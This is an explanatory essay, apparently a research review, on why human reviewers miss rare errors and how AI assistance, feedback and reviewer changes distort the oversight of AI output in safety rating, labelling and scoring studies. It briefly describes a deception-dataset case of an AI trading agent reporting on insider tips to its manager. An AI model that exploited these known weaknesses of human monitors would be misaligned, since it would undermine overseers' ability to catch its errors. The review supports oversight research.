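| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent". This could well happen to a reviewer who approves short outputs one after another, and an undo button would be easy to add. Hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for misses in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the people in their experiment answered in under three seconds on average. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, add that hasty key presses have not held up as a general explanation.

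Radiologists show the effect in their everyday work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, too slowly to make cancer noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. They missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011). The gap may also have causes other than prevalence, since a reader in a test session has no patients waiting and may concentrate harder. The study compares two settings, so it does not show whether the radiologists changed over the nine months.

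The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter as well as the rarity of targets overall. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a detection rate of 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 rarest, which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like. A doctor who corrects clumsy wording in AI drafts every day could therefore still be bad at noticing an invented allergy if she meets only one a year.

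### Why more reviewers may not help

Companies that label data for AI often collect several answers per item and take the majority answer, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that this can fail when targets are rare. They reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as normal or as blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The students knew what share of the cells in each block were blasts, but received no feedback after the practice rounds.

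When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. In another group, where 90% of the cells were blasts, individuals wrongly called more than half of the normal cells blasts, and voting increased that error too. At prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, voting helped.

The arithmetic is easiest with three voters. Suppose each has the same independent chance $p$ of recognising a blast. The majority is right if all three recognise it, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. One person is more likely to be right than the majority when

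$$p > p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Dividing by $p$ and rearranging gives $(1-2p)(1-p) > 0$, which is true whenever $p$ is below one half. The table shows how the difference grows with seven voters.

| Chance that one person recognises the blast | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 48.9% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% |

If every blast were equally hard to recognise, voting would do only slight harm at the students' average of 48.9%. But some are harder than others, and if only 30% of people would recognise a cell as a blast, a vote will almost certainly label it normal. Voting makes mistakes that most people share more common, even though it removes those that differ from person to person.

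An organisation that adds a second and third reviewer to catch rare AI errors could have the same problem if it follows the majority. Its reviewers would also agree with one another, which it might take as a sign of quality. Looking more closely whenever any one reviewer flags an output would avoid the problem but produce more false alarms.

### When people widen the category instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they would have called "not blue" at the start.

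In further experiments, the change persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered them money for being consistent. It also appeared in more complicated judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

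Judging proposals is closer to reviewing AI text than searching luggage is. A reviewer who behaved like Levari's ethics board would flag ever smaller faults as the AI improved. This is also calibration drift, toward flagging too much. She would not miss serious errors more often, but the number of flags would fall more slowly than the number of faults, so her employer would underestimate how much the AI had improved.

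Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the contradiction, because Levari's participants had received none, whereas participants in many search experiments learned after every answer whether they were right. They repeated the dot experiment online with 60 people and analysed the results of 51. Each person saw the share of blue dots fall from 50% to 10%, once with feedback and once without. After the fall, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when they had feedback and more of them blue when they did not. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed.

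The researchers' explanation is that people monitor whatever they can see. Someone without feedback sees only her own answers. When she notices that she is saying "no" more often, she may suspect that she has become too strict and start saying "yes" to doubtful cases. Someone with feedback also sees her errors. When targets are rare, most of those errors are false alarms because most cases contain no target, so she says "yes" less often.

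Feedback can't fully explain these misses, though. The radiologists in the clinic, the students who classified blood cells and the people who looked for tools all missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even though they got no feedback on each answer. But they knew that targets were rare, from experience or because the researchers had told them. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) make this point in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, and in one condition of their own experiment, participants had neither source of knowledge. They tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, while the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups demanded more evidence before calling a cell a blast after the share fell, though the professionals' standard rose less than the novices'. Without feedback, neither group's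 standard changed significantly.

People seem to demand more evidence when they know or learn that targets are rare. When they don't know, they may widen the category, though less reliably and mostly when the category is vague, as with "blue" or "unethical". A wrong dose is a fairly clear error, and a doctor who has read hundreds of sound drafts knows that wrong doses are rare, so she would probably demand more evidence. A person who judges whether a chatbot's replies are "unhelpful", and never hears whether anyone else agrees, could widen the category instead.

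The blood-cell experiment also shows that a standard can persist after the reason for it has gone. Some of the novices had feedback first, and by the end of that part 20% of the cells were blasts. They then went straight into a block without feedback in which half of the cells were blasts again. Their standard, measured as $c$, averaged 0.83 over the first 60 cells of the new block and 0.91 over the last 60, so they were still demanding a lot of evidence and showed no sign of returning towards a neutral standard of 0. The professionals didn't adjust either.

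This is evidence of change over time, though only over 120 cells. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, the effects of prevalence and feedback also carried over from one block to the next. CREST, a British centre for security research, writes that people's expectation of how often a target will appear builds up slowly, and that long-term experience influences them more than recent trials do. That makes drift over months plausible, but most of the experiments last about an hour.

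### When demanding more evidence is right

A reviewer who demands more evidence as errors become rarer may be doing exactly what she should. Suppose she thinks, after reading an output, that it is faulty with probability $P$. Let $M$ be the cost of missing a fault and $A$ the cost of a false alarm. If she passes the output, the expected cost is $PM$. If she flags it, the expected cost is $(1-P)A$. She should flag it when the first is larger, which means when

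$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{A}{M}.$$

Her $P$ should depend on the prevalence of faults, $\pi$, and on the evidence in the output itself. Let $L$ be the strength of that evidence, meaning how many times likelier a faulty output is than a sound one to give her this impression. By Bayes' theorem, the odds $P/(1-P)$ equal $L$ times $\pi/(1-\pi)$, so she should flag the output when

$$L > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{A}{M}.$$

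If missing a fault is as bad as flagging a sound output, and half of the outputs are faulty, a reviewer should flag any output whose features are more common in faulty outputs than in sound ones. If 10% are faulty, she should flag an output only if its features are more than 9 times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones. If 1% are faulty, they should be more than 99 times as common.

The table applies this rule to the reviewer from the first section, who has a $d'$ of 2.12. (The best cut-off is then $c = \ln L^{*}/d'$, where $L^{*}$ is the right-hand side of the rule.)

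| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best catch rate, 10% faulty | False alarms | Best catch rate, 1% faulty | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 51% | 1.8% | 13% | 0.06% |
| 20 times | 92% | 25% | 62% | 3.5% |
| 100 times | 99% | 53% | 86% | 15% |

The best catch rate falls in every row as faults become rarer, so a falling catch rate does not by itself show that a reviewer has gone wrong. How far it should fall depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A reviewer can reasonably let most of the AI's remaining errors through if they are awkward sentences. But if they are wrong doses, and missing one is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should still catch 86% of them at a prevalence of 1%. If she instead used the standard that is best when misses and false alarms are equally bad, she would catch 13%, and her mistakes would do three times as much harm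 in total.

The professionals in the blood-cell experiment did not overreact to rarity, if the aim was to make as few mistakes as possible. According to the study's regression, when they worked with feedback at 20% prevalence, they had a $d'$ of about 1.6 and their standard was at a $c$ of about 0.27. The best value for accuracy would have been about 0.86, so they had moved less than a third of the way there from neutral. But their standard would be ideal only if a miss were about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed leukaemia is surely worse than that compared with a needless second look, although missing one cell in a sample isn't the same as missing the disease. The experiment offered a prize for the best performance and its feedback counted both kinds of mistake equally, so participants had little reason to treat misses as worse.

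This suggests that the problem is more a mismatch between the feedback reviewers learn from and the harm their mistakes do than a failure to reason about rare events. False alarms are common and quickly become obvious, while misses are rare and may never be discovered. A reviewer who adjusts sensibly to the mistakes she hears about will therefore demand too much evidence before flagging an error.

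She also has to know the prevalence of errors, which is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that an AI errs less often than the 0.85% threshold for checking in Lijo's example, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it. In the same example, a tenfold overestimate loses a worker about 7 minutes per task, roughly a fifth of the loss from a tenfold underestimate.

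### Feedback with more positives in it

If people learn from feedback how rare targets are, an organisation could change what they learn by choosing which items they get feedback on. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Centaur Labs, which employs two of the researchers, runs the platform. A third of the images had reference answers, and participants received feedback and scores only on these. The other two-thirds were the images that needed labels.

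Blasts always made up 20% of the images to be labelled, but the researchers set their share of the feedback images at either 20% or 50%. They asked some participants for a yes or no on whether the cell was a blast, and others for the probability that it was. Each of the 290 participants saw only one of the four combinations.

Balanced feedback worked as intended. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, participants missed fewer of the blasts they had to label and raised more false alarms, whichever way they answered. But they also saw more blasts overall, about 30% of all images compared with 20% in the other condition, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

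The other remedy was to correct the answers afterwards. If people systematically underestimate the probability of a blast, their answers on images with reference answers will show by how much. Epping and colleagues replaced each stated probability $p$ with a corrected one, $f(p)$, using

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the estimates and $\beta$ shifts them all up or down. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, a stated 35% becomes 59%. They first corrected each person separately, then averaged nine people's estimates for each image and corrected the averages. The table gives the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts, counting any estimate above 50% as a "yes".

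| Who labelled the cell | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and together | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals made them miss more blasts, and Epping and colleagues suggest that the method can overcorrect. Another possible explanation is that a cut-off of 50% treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Under the rule for the best standard, a person who can't tell blasts from normal cells very well should then seldom say "yes" at a prevalence of 20%. Among 1,000 cells, the correction raises misses from about 75 to 116 but cuts false alarms from about 100 to 24, so total mistakes fall from about 175 to 140.

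Nine people together have much better evidence than one, but averaging their cautious estimates produces another cautious estimate. In one example from the study, about three-quarters of the cells with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction raised many of these estimates above 50%, which is why misses fell so far while false alarms stayed near 3%.

Errors in the labels also carried over to the AI trained on them. Image classifiers trained on the uncorrected yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly below the miss rate in the labels. Among classifiers trained on labels from the 20% condition, those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest blasts.

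Balanced feedback is not always an improvement. If it returns people to a neutral standard, that standard is best only when a miss is $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as bad as a false alarm, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. This ratio is 4 at a prevalence of 20% and 99 at 1%. Epping and colleagues recommend balanced feedback mainly where misses are worse than false alarms. They also advise organisations to measure performance on a separate set of items with the same prevalence as the real work, because people who have just seen many positives will be unusually good at finding more.

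Most other remedies have done worse. Wolfe's team tried seven in 2007, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list further failures, such as using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

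Becker's team had more success when they scattered 50 extra displays, each with a known target and feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. This raised detection in the ordinary displays about as much as a single burst did, and it is similar to how airports already plant threat images. But when people had to look for two different letters, they mainly got better at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

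Planting wrong doses in the AI drafts a doctor reviews might therefore do little to help her notice when a draft omits an allergy. Following the DiagnosUs design, with one feedback item for every two real ones, would also give reviewers 50% more to read.

### Rarer errors from a better AI

Applying these results to the review of AI output is an inference. The experiments changed how often a weapon, a tumour or a blast cell appeared, whereas improving an AI changes how often its output is wrong. The tasks are very similar, because in each a person searches mostly sound items for an occasional bad one. But an AI's errors are more varied than blast cells, and a reviewer has opinions about the AI that a baggage screener wouldn't have about a suitcase.

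There is little direct evidence on whether people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves. Caruso and colleagues mention experiments by Kunar on computer-aided detection and AI cues in searches for rare targets, but these concern how help from a machine affects the search. Lijo's test of stated error rates comes closer to the question, but its reviewer was an AI.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how many errors people saw an AI make and whether these were on easy or hard tasks. The experiment used bids to measure how much people wanted to use the AI, and did not test whether they would catch its errors. The paper also cites two earlier findings that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy than when it fails at something hard. If so, an AI that has stopped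 making silly mistakes but still makes subtle ones may seem more reliable than it is, and its reviewers would then demand more evidence before calling an output wrong than the true error rate justifies.

If the prevalence effect carries over, the catch rates in the earlier sections are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday work. In the experiments by Biro's, Taib's and Dratsch's teams, nearly a quarter of the cases contained AI errors that reviewers had to catch. Few hospitals would keep a tool with that error rate, so their reviewers see errors much less often than the participants did.

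Even so, better AI would usually mean that fewer faulty outputs get past reviewers. If the 2005 miss rates applied to AI outputs, a reviewer would let through 35 faulty outputs per 1,000 when half were faulty, and only 3 when 1% were. If she missed the same share of faults in both cases, the 3 would be fewer than one, so her higher miss rate would cancel only a small part of the gain.

The greater danger, as in the first section's example, is that an update makes the AI worse again and the reviewer does not readjust. The novices who kept their old standard when blasts became common again had no feedback about the change. A doctor who signs AI drafts usually has no such feedback either.

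## Raters judging AI answers for safety

AI developers pay people, usually called raters, to judge AI answers, and use the judgments to train models and test whether the models are safe. Raters decide, for example, whether a chatbot has lied or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The answers are getting longer and harder to check, so researchers have tried giving raters an AI assistant. The assistant also makes mistakes, which the rater has to notice.

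Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two such assistants on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They recruited 416 paid participants through the website Prolific. For each question, three raters answered alone, three with the first assistant and three with the second, for 35,613 judgments in all. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and compared its most common answer with a reference answer.

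The first assistant was the AI model Claude Sonnet, which offered up to three candidate answers with a short argument for each. People tend to defer to the answer an AI ranks first or presents with the most confidence, so the researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence. The second assistant, Gemini, split each question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest, often very few, to the rater. On the largest dataset, which covers cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

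### Steady accuracy with fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues measured the committees' accuracy separately on the questions that the model gets right by itself and on those it gets wrong. Let $q_1$ be the share of questions that the committee answers correctly when the model is right, and $q_0$ the share that it answers correctly when the model is wrong. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all questions, the committee's overall accuracy is

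$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0.$$

Sonnet by itself was right on 65.3% of the questions. Without assistance, the committees' accuracy was

$$0.653 \times 0.762 + 0.347 \times 0.367 = 62.5\%,$$

and with Sonnet's candidate answers it was

$$0.653 \times 0.835 + 0.347 \times 0.206 = 61.7\%.$$

The table adds the figures for Gemini, which was right on about 63.4% of the questions by itself. (The values of $q_1$ follow from the paper's other figures.)

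| Committee | Right where the model is right ($q_1$) | Right where the model is wrong ($q_0$) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet gets 347 of every 1,000 questions wrong. Unassisted committees answer 127 of those correctly, but committees assisted by Sonnet answer only 71, a fall of 44%. The assisted committees offset most of this loss by answering 48 more questions correctly where Sonnet is right. With Gemini, the gain exceeds the loss, so overall accuracy rises by two points even though committees correct 40% fewer of the model's errors. Anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that Sonnet made almost no difference and that Gemini helped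 modestly.

Overall accuracy also depends on how good the model is. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ stayed as they are in the table, Sonnet's help would raise it whenever the model was right on more than about 69% of questions. At 90%, accuracy would rise from 72.3% to 77.2%, but the committees would still correct 44% fewer of the model's errors. As in the first section, a better AI can make weaker reviewing harder to notice.

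### Whether the lost corrections matter

If the committee makes the final decision and all errors are equally bad, Gemini's assistance is an improvement because it raises overall accuracy. But unassisted committees were slightly less accurate than either model, so an organisation that wanted only the highest average accuracy could do without raters. Raters are still useful because they make different mistakes from the models. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

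Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted committee would be right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with about 72% if the committee were assisted. No one has yet come close to either figure. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and even the best rule for choosing between the two answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the more accurate source. For now, the lost corrections are therefore mostly a loss of potential accuracy. They would matter more to an organisation that was good at spotting doubtful AI answers and sent only those to people.

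Some of the corrections were also probably luck. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who flips a coin "corrects" half of the model's errors and overrules half of its right answers. In the dataset where raters judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, unassisted committees were right on only 46.9% of the test questions. In another, where raters picked which of two replies a user had preferred, they were right on 46.1%. When raters adopt an assistant's opinion instead of guessing, $q_0$ falls even though they have lost no skill.

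The household-robot dataset gives better evidence of a real loss, because people were good at the task. Unassisted committees were right on 84.7% of its test questions. On tasks that named the objects and actions explicitly, they refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. Committees' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's, so they let through nearly twice as many with Sonnet as they did unassisted. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance, which suggests that they had become more lenient towards all plans.

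### Moving towards the AI's standard

Assistance could also make raters stricter. In one conversation from the deception dataset, an AI trading agent buys shares after several insider tips, then tells its manager that it took the tips into account but didn't act on them directly. The reference answer is that this is not deceptive, because the message discloses the tips. All three unassisted raters agreed, but all three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, and they were less confident in their answers. They apparently deferred to Sonnet despite having doubts.

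Sonnet is generally too strict about reports like this one. It wrongly flagged 31 that unassisted committees cleared, while the committees made the opposite mistake on only two. Sonnet is too lenient about robot plans. In both cases the assisted raters seem to have moved towards Sonnet's standard, so an assistant probably causes missed faults if it is too lenient and false alarms if it is too strict.

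The formulas from the first section can be applied roughly here by treating a wrong answer from the model as the "fault", $q_0$ as the catch rate and $1-q_1$ as the false-alarm rate. With Gemini's assistance, $d'$ hardly changes (0.41 before, 0.45 after), but $c$ rises from 0.56 to 1.01. The raters were still about as poor at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but they needed more reason to depart from the model's answer. With Sonnet's candidates, $c$ rises from 0.53 to 0.90 and $d'$ falls from 0.37 to 0.15. These figures are only indicative, because the formulas suit yes-or-no questions. On an open question, a committee can reject the model's wrong answer and still give a wrong one of its own.

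Showing alternatives did little to prevent deference. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer in the deception dataset, and 16% in the dataset of preferred replies. Going by the test results, unassisted committees were right on about 28% and 36% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong in these two datasets, which is low but more than twice as high. The raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they weren't simply following a ranking. They probably chose wrongly both because the argument for the favourite was usually more persuasive and because people find the wrong answer tempting anyway.

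### Large differences between datasets

The small changes in overall accuracy combine large gains and losses. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about bias, drawn from legislation and medical sources. Raters knew little about these questions, and the models were usually right. Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the deception dataset and by 26.3 points on FACTS, a set of difficult factual questions. The nearly flat average depends partly on which datasets the researchers included. Without FACTS, overall accuracy with Sonnet's help would have risen by about one point instead of falling by 0.8.

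FACTS also shows a weakness in how the study measures reliance. The researchers divided questions into "model right" and "model wrong" by the answers the models gave in a separate test, not by the advice raters saw. On FACTS and the cultural questions, the models could search the web during that test, but the assistants could not. Raters will therefore sometimes have followed bad advice on questions counted as "model right", so $q_0$ and $q_1$ only approximate their response to good and bad advice.

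Unassisted committees answered about 80% of the FACTS test questions correctly, which suggests that many raters looked the answers up, although the researchers don't know whether they did. Raters who already had three plausible answers may have searched less. If so, less checking caused part of the decline, and clearer instructions might reverse that part.

### How far to trust the result

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational because their records do not show that they assigned raters to conditions at random. This matters most for the robot plans, where only 11 people made the unassisted judgments, compared with 21 who had Sonnet's help and 43 who had Gemini's. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could explain some of the gap on unsafe plans.

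Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. The researchers accepted datasets with label accuracy as low as 90%, and they mention one task, slicing a potato "without guidance", where the official answer of "refuse" is debatable. Mislabeled questions would be concentrated among those the model seems to get wrong. Raters who followed the model's sound answer to a mislabeled question would appear to have missed an error.

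The averages also depended on how the team processed the data. At one stage its software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings on the cultural questions, because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format, but almost none of the ratings made with Gemini's help. This error accounted for most of Gemini's apparent advantage on the dataset until the team corrected it. The falls in $q_0$ are much larger than the changes in overall accuracy, and they also appear when the researchers score raters individually and give each dataset equal weight. They are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

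The raters were paid online workers, not specialists. They had no continuing responsibility for a product and may have had little reason to resist a convincing argument. Professional safety evaluators might do better, though the radiologists and physicians in earlier sections also followed wrong AI output.

### Earlier experiments with raters

Two earlier studies by overlapping teams had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The researchers divided the raters into ten groups, nine of which saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The table shows the results for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

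| What raters saw | Right where the AI is right | Right where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unassisted |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best where it was right and worst where it was wrong, so their average didn't improve significantly. Those who saw only the evidence did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. Raters may therefore fail to correct the AI's mistakes more because they see its conclusion than because they have its help.

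*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found no drop in how often raters corrected an AI's errors when it assisted them. Raters saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had little confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. Unassisted people answered only 28.4% of these questions correctly, so there were few corrections that assistance could have prevented. Assistance may do more harm on questions that people can answer well without it.

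AI assistance can also distort the reference answers used to evaluate models. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, and showed some of them suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure that penalises both missed and superfluous labels and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

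The assisted labellers passed basic checks of understanding as often as the others, generally felt more confident, and agreed with one another more. When the software highlighted the AI's suggestions in advance, the share of those suggestions that all five labellers accepted rose from 8% to 38%. Labels that follow an AI's suggestions are a poor test of that AI, but a company might take the agreement as evidence that the labels are reliable. The themes were a matter of interpretation, so nobody can say that the unassisted labels were more correct.

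### Experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos

Experts did somewhat better in a July 2026 study, though they too missed most of the errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

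The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about 0.7, so they could tell good ratings from bad ones fairly well but leaned towards accepting the AI's ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They were also somewhat better at catching undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

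On the ratings that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error against the reference answers fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. They also agreed with one another more. The error fell by less, 0.05 to 0.10 points, when measured against reference answers based only on the experts' first ratings, because the researcher who set the main reference answers had consulted the AI's comments. Still, a school that checked only the experts' accuracy and agreement would see improvement but not learn that they were accepting more than half of the AI's serious errors.

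Experts who doubted an AI rating often left their own rating unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues present this as a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it, but the experts had already given their own ratings, and ignoring a bad suggestion is often right. The small difference between the two rates mainly shows that a log of revisions would be a poor measure of whether experts had noticed the AI's errors.

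### What happens over time

Shi's and Dong's studies measure the immediate effect of AI advice. Neither tests whether raters defer more after months of working with an assistant, so neither is evidence of calibration drift.

Jain and colleagues' results suggest that raters improve with practice. When they returned to the same pool of raters for a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence that had helped them before no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered overall accuracy on the difficult sentences. Because the raters had become better at the task, they had more to lose by deferring to the AI. An organisation that tested its assistant only once, with new raters, could miss this change.

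Better evidence that raters' standards shift comes from people who judged answers without an assistant. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. They used only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Over that period, 17.1% of the votes on these models were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise.

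When voters did choose a winner, they preferred the stronger model about as often as before, at least in 2024, when most of the voting took place. This resembles the forced-choice test in the first section. Voters could still tell better answers from worse ones, but they became stricter about which answers they would accept, whereas one would fear that a tired or over-trusting reviewer would become more lenient. This drift fits the earlier finding that people without feedback may widen a vague category such as "bad" when clear examples become rare, although Chen and colleagues attribute it to expectations that rise as AI improves.

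Across the whole website, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. The share barely changed because the site had added better models while voters had become harder to please.

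## Five months of scoring an AI job interviewer

Voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter, which concealed an improvement in the models. The arrival of a stricter reviewer had much the same effect at micro1, a company that recruits people for remote work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines how the company scores Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video call. Zara conducts tens of thousands of interviews a week, and three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from late March to August 2026.

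The recordings came in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. Reviewers used a checklist to score each recording in nine areas, such as latency (how long Zara takes to respond), interruptions and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, measured in standard deviations. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped call, and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10. Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, while reviewer C scored only 47 recordings.

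### How a new reviewer can look like a change in the AI

The study treats each score as the sum of three things. Let $y_{irt}$ be the score that reviewer $r$ gives to recording $i$ from batch $t$. Then

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt},$$

where $\theta_t$ is Zara's reliability at the time, $\gamma_r$ is the reviewer's severity, and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is noise, including how difficult that particular interview was. A strict reviewer has a low $\gamma_r$, because strictness lowers scores.

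Companies usually look at the average score for each batch. Let $s_r$ be the share of a batch that reviewer $r$ scores, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change from one batch to a later one. Apart from noise, the change in the average score $\bar{y}$ is then

$$\Delta\bar{y} = \Delta\theta + \sum_r \gamma_r\,\Delta s_r.$$

The first term is the change in Zara, and the sum is the effect of a change in who reviewed. Someone who sees only the averages can't tell the two apart.

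A and B scored recordings from the same batches, so a consistent difference between their scores reflects a difference in their severity rather than a change in Zara. Because A scored every batch, changes in A's scores from batch to batch reflect changes in Zara. This assumes that B did not happen to get harder interviews than A, and that neither reviewer's severity changed.

Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did. The raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from no change. The average adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.102 a month, and A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124.

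On 9 May, A was still the only reviewer. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by $0.43 \times 0.79 = 0.34$ and cancelled most of Zara's improvement. The table shows this and a hypothetical case in which B later leaves. (The actual figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

| | Change in Zara | Effect of who reviewed | Change in the raw average |
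|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May to 10 August | +0.48 | −0.34 | +0.13 |
| Hypothetical: B leaves and Zara gets worse | −0.34 | +0.34 | 0.00 |

If B left and A scored everything again, the average would rise by 0.34 even if Zara stayed the same. Zara could therefore lose about 70% of its gain since May without changing the company's average score.

The new reviewer, B, made Zara look better on critical failures. B was stricter than A on the checklist, but B's rate of flagging critical failures was 2.2 percentage points lower than A's in the same batches. The raw rate of critical failures fell by 1.16 points a month. After adjustment, it fell by 0.78 points a month, a decline that could be due to chance.

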